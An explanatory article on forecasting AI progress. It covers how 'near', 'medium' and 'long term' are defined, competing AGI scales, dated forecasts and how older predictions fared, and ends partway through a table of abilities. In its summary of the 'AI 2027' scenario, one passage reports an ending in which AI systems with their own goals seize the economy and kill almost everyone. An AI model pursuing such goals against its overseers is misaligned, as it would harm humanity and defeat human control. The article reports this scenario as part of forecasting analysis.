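# Near-term, medium-term and long-term forecasts of AI, from present-day systems to AGI and superintelligence

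## What do near, medium and long term mean when people talk about AI?

Forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) means estimating what AI systems will be able to do, by when, and with what effect on society. AI researchers, economists, company heads and professional forecasters all publish such estimates, and most of them divide the future into stages. The near term covers systems already in use or almost ready, the long term covers machines that match or surpass people in every area, and the medium term covers everything in between. People use these labels to refer to dates, but also to how capable AI is, how well anyone understands it and how much is at stake. When they use the same label for different things, they often end up arguing about different questions.

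### Narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence

Narrow AI is AI built or evaluated for one task or a few related tasks, such as playing chess, filtering spam or looking for tumours in scans. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled people across most or all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

AGI has no single agreed definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, lists eight related definitions. The founding charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sets the threshold at "most economically valuable work". A stricter definition requires a system to equal or beat the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" is defined by its effects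 instead of its capabilities, and must change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Another definition, drawn from psychology, scores a system on ten cognitive domains. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, uses AGI to mean AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at expert level, including projects that last months, so an AI without a body could qualify.

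The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay from early 2026, that the term AGI is still useful, though some commentators conclude otherwise. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it plainly and pack ropes for it, but once they reach the first haze they cannot agree on whether they are inside the cloud. Superintelligence is the clear air above. Ord thinks we have already reached the haze. A piece in *Nature* in February 2026 argued that the best current systems count as AGI, and although Ord would set the bar higher, he concedes that this is debatable. The term is therefore most useful for planning from a distance, and any date given for AGI needs to come with a definition.

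### A forecast is a spread of dates

A forecaster who names one year for AGI is usually summarizing a probability distribution, which gives the probability *F(t)* that AGI will have arrived by each date *t*. The median forecast is the date at which *F(t)* reaches 50%. The 25–75% range runs from the date at which *F(t)* reaches 25% to the date at which it reaches 75%. The forecaster therefore puts half of the probability on AGI arriving within the range, a quarter on it arriving earlier, and a quarter on it arriving later or never.

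Ord reproduces an example from Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo forecast when AI would be "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive before the US presidential term ends in January 2029, a further 35% for the next term and 13% for the one after that, so *F* is 28% in January 2029, 63% in January 2033 and 76% in January 2037. The median fell in 2030, and the 25–75% range ran from about 2028 to about 2036. The most likely year was 2028, although Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The distribution has a long tail to the right, and its 10–90% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

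Ord complains that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand "between three and five". His complaint is fair, and it applies to all kinds of forecasters. His own median forecast for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred years away.

Such curves also move quickly. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of that happening before 2029 at 50%. These forecasts are for a different milestone from the one in Ord's example, so they do not belong on the same curve as his.

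### Four things under one label

If every forecast came as a curve with a definition attached, "near-term" and "long-term" would do little harm. Mostly they stand alone. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, went through the ways in which researchers on AI and society had used the pair and found four different dimensions tangled together:

- **Capabilities:** whether the concern is with current systems or with much more advanced ones.
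- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society fall now or far into the future.
- **Certainty:** whether people understand the issue fairly well or have to speculate.
- **Extremity:** whether effects of any size matter or chiefly the very large ones.

All four are matters of degree, and a single author may switch between them. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, for instance, defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise mainly when AI is "much more advanced". Prunkl and Whittlestone treat only capabilities and impacts as true meanings of "near" and "long". They suggest that certainty and extremity are better understood as people's reasons for choosing one kind of problem over another.

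AI that is near-term in capability could still be in use decades later. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Seth Baum (2020) gives the example of the B-52H bomber, which the United States built in the 1960s and plans to fly through the 2050s. He imagines the air force fitting it with the AI of the day and leaving that software in place for the next thirty years. Some long-lived military systems do keep old computers. A 2016 report described US nuclear weapon systems that still ran on 8-inch floppy disks from the 1970s. Prunkl and Whittlestone raise a civilian version, in which present-day algorithms that perpetuate injustice might leave inequalities that nobody can later reverse.

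AI that counts as "long-term" by capability could also arrive soon. If Lifland and colleagues are right, an automated researcher that outdoes the best human teams will arrive in 2027.

Such confusion has led real arguments off track. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with survey data showing that experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about whether work on the risk was important and tractable today, which a survey of dates cannot settle.

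### Why some writers proposed a medium term

In *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, Parson, Re and colleagues (2019) found one cluster of work on existing applications, such as biased algorithms and liability for self-driving cars, and another on existential risk, with little study of the wide range between them. They defined this medium term by AI's role in society and the degree of human control rather than by years. It begins when AI outgrows the roles that existing people and organisations now fill. For example, AI might coordinate economic activity on a larger scale than any present firm, or take over functions of legislatures and courts. The medium term lasts only as long as people still develop and deploy AI under a substantial degree of human control. The category is meant to cover the profound changes that AI could bring to society without superintelligence.

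Baum took up the idea a year later and listed six criteria for separating the terms: date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impact and urgency. He chose to define the near term by feasibility and the long term by capability. Near-term AI already exists or has a clear path to completion without major research breakthroughs. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI is everything else. This mix of criteria fits common usage, but Baum acknowledges that it blurs the chronology. Under these definitions, the medium term could be very short.

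Baum also wanted to find common ground between people who care about present AI and people who care about radically advanced AI. His "medium-term AI hypothesis" holds that there is an intermediate period that matters to both groups. His clearest example is autonomous weapons. Much of the debate about them depends on whether a machine can tell a combatant from a civilian. In 2020 Baum judged that near-term AI could not do this adequately but that medium-term AI might, which gave people worried about today's weapons a reason to look further ahead. He allowed that the medium term could instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain to interest the first group and not advanced enough to interest the second. He examined governance institutions, collective action, corporate development and the military, and found some support for the hypothesis and some unclear results, but he did not survey either group.

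Writers who attach years to these labels choose different ones. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) defines the short-to-medium term as the next two years and the long term as the next ten. The leaders and experts it surveyed ranked adverse outcomes of AI 30th among global risks over two years but 5th over ten. Prunkl and Whittlestone use five to ten years as their example of medium-term impacts. Arguments about AGI have used longer timescales. In *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short*, Helen Toner (2025) recalls that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, people with "short timelines" thought advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while people with "long timelines" saw no sign of it in the next 30. An event eight years away is medium-term for Prunkl and Whittlestone and long-term for the World Economic Forum, while before ChatGPT a forecast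 of AGI in eight years would have counted as a very short timeline.

The timelines that people call short or long for AGI have since become shorter. Ord's example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work was 2045. Before ChatGPT, a twenty-year forecast would have counted as short.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

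A forecast that includes a year and a definition can still mislead if it doesn't specify what should happen in that year. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates. The capability date is when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. The deployment date is when people use that ability in widespread products or workflows. The transformation date is when AI begins to measurably affect productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a large scale.

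Computer scientists typically forecast what AI will be able to do, while economists typically forecast how it will transform the economy. A researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major labour effect until 2045 can therefore both be right. For example, a company might build AGI in 2030 but keep it in-house for legal or security reasons. If customers got access some years later and firms then had to reorganise work around it, employment figures might not change much until 2045.

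These views can be reconciled only under two conditions. One is that "AGI" refers to a capability rather than its effects. Ord's threshold for transformative AI is dramatic change in the world, such as AI having made half of all people permanently unemployable. Under that definition, a 2030 arrival could already include the labour effect that the economist denies. Other definitions fall between the two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, whose expert panel gave a median of 2050, specified a commercially available system, so one used only inside a laboratory would not count.

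The other condition is a long gap between the dates. Electrification had such a gap, with sector-wide productivity gains in factories coming two to four decades after the first adoption. But software spreads much faster than wiring, and Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. Someone who expects that will find a fifteen-year gap hard to believe, and in that case the researcher and the economist do disagree.

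### The dispute over attention

The labels also came to identify two camps, which Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called "presentists" and "futurists". Presentists hold that talk of distant AI distracts from the harm that existing systems do through bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Some add that the distant problems are too obscure to work on. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, for example, compared worrying about them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Futurists answer that the stakes of superintelligence far outweigh everything else and that preparation may take decades.

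Researchers focused on immediate risks and those focused on existential risks could each argue that their concerns were neglected. Parson and colleagues observed in 2019 that existential scenarios dominated popular accounts so much that researchers on immediate risks at first struggled to be heard. But more scholarly work addressed immediate concerns than existential ones.

Baum proposed that everyone who cares about AI's effects on society should support technical research and policy that serve both the near and the long term. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh described "two seemingly separate communities" and called for a bridge between them. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed doing this through an "incompletely theorized agreement", a concept from constitutional law in which people who cannot settle a question of principle agree on a practical measure, each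 for their own reasons. It suits cases where the disagreement looks intractable and the shared practical problem is urgent. A presentist and a futurist could back the same AI policy without agreeing on whether AGI is coming.

Stix and Maas use historical cases to argue that a field benefits when its experts are united. Biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, and a united group of experts helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting anti-ballistic missiles, whereas a public quarrel in 2003 left a distorted picture of nanotechnology. Three selected cases cannot establish a general rule, and they do not test the presentists' claim that attention to distant AI takes attention away from present harms. Stix and Maas warn against assuming that policymakers have a fixed amount of attention for which the camps must compete, but they do not measure whether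 the amount is fixed.

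## What do people expect at each stage, and how have the lists changed?

The best-known way to divide the future of AI has three stages, in order but without dates: narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. Researchers at AI companies have since drawn up finer scales of the same kind, and other forecasters have put a year on each stage, which can turn out to be too early or too late. A list without dates can be wrong only if the stages arrive in a different order, and some lists are worded so that this can't happen.

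### Scales that give only an order

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) replaced the single line from narrow AI to superintelligence with a grid. One side measures performance, or how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. The other measures generality, or the range of tasks it can do that well. The grid classes systems as either narrow, handling one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, or general, handling a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

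| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or slightly better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
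| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None (this would be superintelligence) |

A system's overall level is the minimum it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the best language models were Competent at short essays and simple code but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy, which made them Level 1 overall. They thought most existing definitions of AGI came closest to Level 2, but the one in OpenAI's charter fitted Level 4 better.

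Unlike the three-step sequence, the grid accounts for narrow AI that surpasses humans before AGI exists. AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, was already better than any scientist at that task when no general system could match the median skilled adult at most tasks.

The levels must be reached in order, because a system at the 99th percentile has also passed the 50th, but they could be reached at almost the same time. Morris and colleagues expected uneven progress and suggested that a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level especially fast.

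The grid is hard to apply to real systems because Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on their levels, argues that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such measures, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to treating generality as all or nothing. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has five levels of generality.

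OpenAI's scale ranks kinds of work instead of degrees of skill. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) listed its five levels from a company document that Bloomberg had reproduced:

1. Chatbots, which converse.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level.
3. Agents, which take actions.
4. Innovators, which help with invention.
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organisation.

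OpenAI showed the scale to its employees on 9 July 2024. PYMNTS reported that the company placed itself at Level 1, close to Level 2, and described agents as systems that could spend several days acting for a user. Goldman (2024) asked in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress* where AGI, the company's stated goal, was supposed to fall on the scale.

The stages are different kinds of work, so their order is a prediction and could be wrong. OpenAI put agents before innovators. Morris and colleagues used the opposite order in a separate scale of autonomy, placing AI that leads scientific work one step before the fully autonomous agent, which they thought would probably need Exceptional AGI or superintelligence. They disagree partly because they define "agent" differently. OpenAI meant a system that works unattended for a few days, while Morris and colleagues meant one that people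 could trust to work without continuous oversight and to know when to consult them.

Both scales also encourage readers to assume that AI will keep advancing. *The future of AI*, a set of five scenarios for policymakers from the Centre for Future Generations, includes one called "Plateau", in which developers run short of good training data and AI settles into useful but narrow applications. In one of that scenario's two endings, AGI shows no sign of arriving.

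### Schedules with dates

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also reported strong progress towards the second goal.

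Much of the published evidence is about how heavily OpenAI's researchers use AI. By mid-August, coding agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. This heavy use shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how good the agents are at research. Figures on completed tasks are more informative about that. Success rates generally rose between January and July, yet people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents produced, and people still chose the research priorities.

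This is consistent with the announcement, because an intern under this definition works under direction. But if "researcher" means a system that decides what is worth studying, OpenAI still has a long way to go by March 2028. OpenAI also defined the test itself and judged whether it had passed.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario that follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, through to superintelligence. In mid-2025 the public is introduced to AI agents that can order a meal or add up a spreadsheet but often make mistakes. Coding agents take instructions through workplace chat and sometimes save engineers days of work. By early 2026, AI is making progress in AI software 50% faster.

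The later milestones all fall in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, defined them as follows:

- **Superhuman coder (March):** AI that does the coding of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast. The company can run 30 such agents for every human researcher on 5% of its computing power.
- **Superhuman AI researcher (August):** AI that does the same for the whole job of the best AI researcher, including the choice of experiments.
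- **Superintelligent AI researcher (November):** AI that is further above the best human researcher than that person is above the median one, by a factor of two.
- **Superintelligence (December):** AI with a comparable lead over the best human professionals at every cognitive task.

The story then splits into two endings. In the one its writers thought more likely, the companies keep racing, and AI systems with their own goals gain control of the economy and kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the leading company slows down for a few months and makes its AI safe.

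Coding comes before research here partly by definition, since coding is one part of an AI researcher's job. Kokotajlo and Lifland also thought coding would be easier to automate than choosing experiments, because there is more data to train on and it is easier to check whether code works. Each milestone then shortens the wait for the next one. They guessed that humans alone would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher. With AI multiplying the speed of progress by 5 at the start and by 25 at the end, the four years shrink to about four months. They also gave a 15% chance that there would be no gap at all, partly because people are generally bad at guessing which skills will be harder for AI.

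The dates in the story were earlier than most of the team's own medians. The most likely year for the superhuman coder was 2027, but Lifland's median in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028, while a group of professional forecasters gave 2033. Even if the coder arrived in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. The AI Futures Project's next model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point.

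### Typical examples at each stage

The table below sorts common examples by Baum's definitions, which depend on feasibility and capability instead of dates. Some entries come from Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. In 2016 its panel described life in a typical North American city in 2030, with chapters on transport (Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Transportation (Annotated)*) and robots in the home (Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Home Robots 2030 (Annotated)*).

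| Stage | Example | Expectation | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Voice assistants | Already at the level of the median skilled adult in their narrow task | Morris and colleagues, 2023 |
| Near | Coding agents | Sometimes save engineers hours or days in 2025 | Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 |
| Near | Medical diagnosis | Doctors adopt it where the law allows, between mid-2027 and early 2029 | Centre for Future Generations, scenario starting in mid-2025 |
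| Medium | Driverless transport | "Soon" commonplace | Stone and colleagues, 2016 |
| Medium | Household robots | Robot arms able to handle objects in the home "perhaps around 2025" | Stone and colleagues, 2016 |
| Medium | Automated AI research | March 2028 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Long | AGI | No date; matches the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks | Morris and colleagues, 2023 |
| Long | Superintelligence | December 2027 in the scenario | Kokotajlo and Lifland, April 2025 |

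The forecasts fall in a different order when sorted by year than when sorted by stage. *AI 2027* puts superintelligence three months before OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher, and the forecast date for household robots has already passed.

### Older lists, checked in 2026

The Stanford panel predicted that self-driving vehicles would soon be commonplace and that city-dwellers would then own fewer cars and live further from work. Ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in a number of cities, but people still do the driving nearly everywhere else. Household robots are also behind schedule. The panel expected useful robot arms in the home around 2025, but no robot does housework reliably yet.

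The panel made conflicting forecasts about flying vehicles. Its transport chapter named them among the likely changes to a North American city by 2030, which is still four years away. But in AI100's *Interacting with People*, from the same study, the panel did not expect flying quadcopters to become a common means of transport by then.

A survey from the same year can be checked more precisely because it produced a predicted date for every milestone. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. They asked about AI in general and about when each of 32 specific milestones would become feasible, with at least 24 people answering on each milestone. The researchers expected 20 of the 32 to be feasible within ten years, or by mid-2026.

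Some of the near-term milestones were reached roughly on time or early. The survey's median forecast for AI winning the World Series of Poker was about 2020, and a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker in 2019. The researchers expected AI to write simple algorithms in Python by about 2024, and a history essay that would earn high marks in secondary school by 2026. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues already rated language models Competent at simple coding and short essays. Competent is a slightly lower standard than high marks, but the rating suggests that the essay milestone was reached early.

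The researchers got the order badly wrong further down the list. They expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee by about 2022. They expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, around 2050, and to routinely prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals around 2060.

Advanced mathematics came before folding laundry, which people still do themselves. In September 2026 Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which criticises AI companies for treating famous problems as a benchmark but accepts that AI can now solve major ones. AI has met the survey's requirement for proofs more than thirty years before the median forecast. The milestone also required AI to come up with the theorems by itself, and solving famous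 problems does not show that it can.

A shorter list shows the same reversal. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tasks as a test for AGI (reproduced by Morris and colleagues): understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form. AI now produces formal proofs that a computer can check, but no robot can dependably cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen. In both lists, how hard a task is for humans did not predict the order in which AI learned to do it.

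Of all the items in the survey, respondents gave the longest forecast for automating their own job, AI research. Their median was between 80 and 124 years, depending on where they had studied. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it would work under human supervision, whereas the survey asked about machines that do the whole job better and more cheaply than people. The survey answers were also inconsistent. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. Those tasks include AI research, so the median forecast for automating it should have been no more than 45 years.

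### The AI effect

Lists of stages also change because people remove items from them. Once a machine can do a task, many people stop seeing that task as a sign of intelligence. This is called the AI effect. The usual example is chess, which for decades looked like a good test of machine intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion in 1997, critics attributed the win to fast calculation.

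In their grid, Morris and colleagues rank Grammarly, which corrects spelling and grammar, as Expert Narrow AI, though few of its users would think of it as an expert. They put compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, at Level 0, "No AI", but in the 1950s people called that translation "automatic programming".

Sometimes the change of mind is justified. People had assumed that only a generally intelligent machine could play grandmaster chess. Deep Blue could play at that level but do nothing else, so it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test of general intelligence. Morris and colleagues reason similarly about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in written conversation. Modern language models pass some versions of the test, and Morris and colleagues conclude that passing it isn't enough to establish AGI, partly because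 people are easy to fool.

But anyone who uses this reasoning every time can never lose the argument. AGI then stays equally distant however much AI improves, because each success is reclassified as ordinary software. A forecaster can guard against this by writing down beforehand what would count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, finds that the DeepMind levels offer some protection, since a series of thresholds is harder to move than a single one. In 2023 mathematics was one of the subjects that kept language models at Level 1, and that rating is still on record for comparison. The protection is incomplete because there is no formal procedure for changing the levels or the choice of tests. Morris and colleagues wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding new tasks, so the standard for AGI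 could keep rising even on their scale.

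## What does success at separate tasks show about the distance to a general system?

Some people dismiss each new AI success, and others make the opposite mistake of reading too much into it. Commentators hailed Deep Blue's chess victory as the first step of an AI revolution and later described OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in similar terms. If such conclusions are unsound, a long list of completed tasks is little help in forecasting when AGI will arrive.

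### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI research, called this way of thinking the first-step fallacy. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) quotes his description of it as the belief that AI has been moving along a continuum since the first programs, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

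The argument behind the joke has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Success at one task brings general intelligence closer only if researchers can extend the method behind it to the tasks that remain.
2. A machine can succeed at a task by a method that nobody can extend in this way.
3. Therefore, success at a task does not by itself show that general intelligence is closer.

Dreyfus also thought that the methods of his day would not extend to a general system, because they lacked common sense. The "expert systems" of the 1980s support his view. Programmers built them from rules that specialists followed and wrote down. But the specialists also relied on background knowledge that they never thought to write down, so the programs failed in situations that the rules did not cover.

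Mitchell made the same argument about neural networks. A neural network can learn shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the training data that give the right answer for the wrong reason. By 2021, programs had outscored people on several tests with names like "Reading Comprehension Dataset", and the press announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. The programs had learned to do well on those tests but were still far from reading as people do.

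The argument does not show that AGI is far away. A monkey in a tree and an engineer with a small rocket have both barely left the ground, but the engineer has a method that can go further. A forecaster therefore has to consider how far the methods behind current AI systems can be extended, as well as what those systems can already do.

### Moravec's paradox

People also misjudge which tasks are hard. Moravec's paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

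He explains this by evolution. Animals have been refining sight and movement for up to a billion years, whereas deliberate reasoning is recent, "the thinnest veneer of human thought". The older skills work without conscious effort, so people don't notice how complicated they are. People judge a task's difficulty by the effort it takes them, which is a poor guide to how hard it is to program. A machine can therefore pass the examinations that people find hardest and still lack abilities that toddlers have.

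The 2016 survey's milestones came in the order that Moravec would have expected, with advanced mathematics before laundry. But a shortage of training data would explain that order equally well, since the internet holds a vast amount of text and code and almost no record of what a hand feels as it folds a shirt. If movement is hard because it took so long to evolve, robots should improve slowly, but if the problem is a lack of data, they could improve quickly once models can apply what they learned from text and images to movement.

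Robots have improved quickly in recent months. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, set humanoid robots a series of household challenges, from opening a door with a round knob to buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that robots were beating his tests within months. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), published by the robot-evaluation company Playground, reports that the best system's odds of beating a fixed reference system rose more than ninefold between August and November 2026, compared with 2.4-fold in the year before. Even so, on the benchmarks that Playground has followed longest, the best system could succeed at least 80% of the time on only 43% of the tasks.

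### One model for many tasks

Dreyfus and Mitchell wrote mostly about systems built or trained for one kind of task. The main reply is that a single language model now writes code, proves theorems and controls robots, although nobody built it separately for each. When such a model succeeds at something new, that is better evidence that its method extends to other tasks than a single-task system's success would be.

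The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the other work they retrained for because it lacked their general cognitive skills. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Remote Labor Index*. They think that an AI able to do all present remote work, by contrast, would probably have enough of those skills to take on new jobs as they appeared.

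There is also historical evidence for the reply in *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He pointed out that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had spent years building human knowledge into their programs, and that each time, more general methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook them. His examples come from fields where success is easy to score, so they are weaker evidence about work whose quality is hard to judge.

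Robotics now allows a direct comparison between specialised systems and general models. In Playground's November ranking, language models held the first two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robot control. Results were more mixed a month earlier on RoboColiseum, a simulated test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported that four leading general models far outscored specialised systems at following instructions and understanding space, but that all four lost to a specialised system at handling objects, in tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly, and lifted it properly only after a hint to hold the handles. Knowing how to hold a pot is the kind of common sense that Dreyfus thought was missing.

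Specialised software also helps the general models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in 2026 that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly. They do much better when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained to move the robot.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested how well general models learn such work from a little practice. Each model controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. It practised each task five times, keeping only the notes and code it had written, and then attempted it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of the 100 scored attempts. That is a lot for a model not designed to control robots, but a household robot that failed about four times in ten would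 be of little use.

### LeCun's and Marcus's objections

Two critics accept that language models are versatile but doubt that they will lead to AGI. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that a machine cannot learn how the world works from text alone. A young child learns by watching that unsupported objects fall, and can use that knowledge to plan. LeCun thinks AI needs a similar "world model" to predict the results of actions, and in late 2025 he left Meta to build such systems. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who proposed the five tasks described earlier, argues that neural networks become unreliable when a situation differs too much from their training data. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, which follow explicit rules.

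The test described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) bears on both objections. It is a set of unfamiliar, turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game, and the leading models scored under 1%.

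Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, which also preserves their hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In the adapted setup it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. In November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

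These results weaken LeCun's objection. GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of unfamiliar games as compact logical rules and used them to plan, so a language model can build a working model of at least a simple world. But the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize itself says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of real life. LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, where language models still depend on pretrained controllers and often fail.

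The results also count against Marcus's claim about unfamiliar situations, since the games were designed to be new to the player. He has a stronger case on symbolic methods. When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, the model wrote small programs for each game, including one that solved mazes and one that predicted the movements of patrolling guards. A neural network that writes and runs explicit rules is close to the combination Marcus has recommended, although the model produced the symbolic part itself.

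Earlier versions of the test show that a high score does not by itself establish generality. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the series, notes that scores on the first version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. By May 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on the first version but only 3% on the second, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A forecaster who had treated the first score as a measure of general reasoning would have greatly overestimated the second. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 95.8% on the second version. ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and it is considering how to test open-ended innovation next.

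### A profile of ten abilities

The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores came largely from how each setup handled memory. Memory is also AI's weakest area in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus, 2025), the most detailed attempt to measure AGI against human abilities. The paper defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated person. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests, and adapts tasks that psychologists use with people. Each ability is worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

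| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
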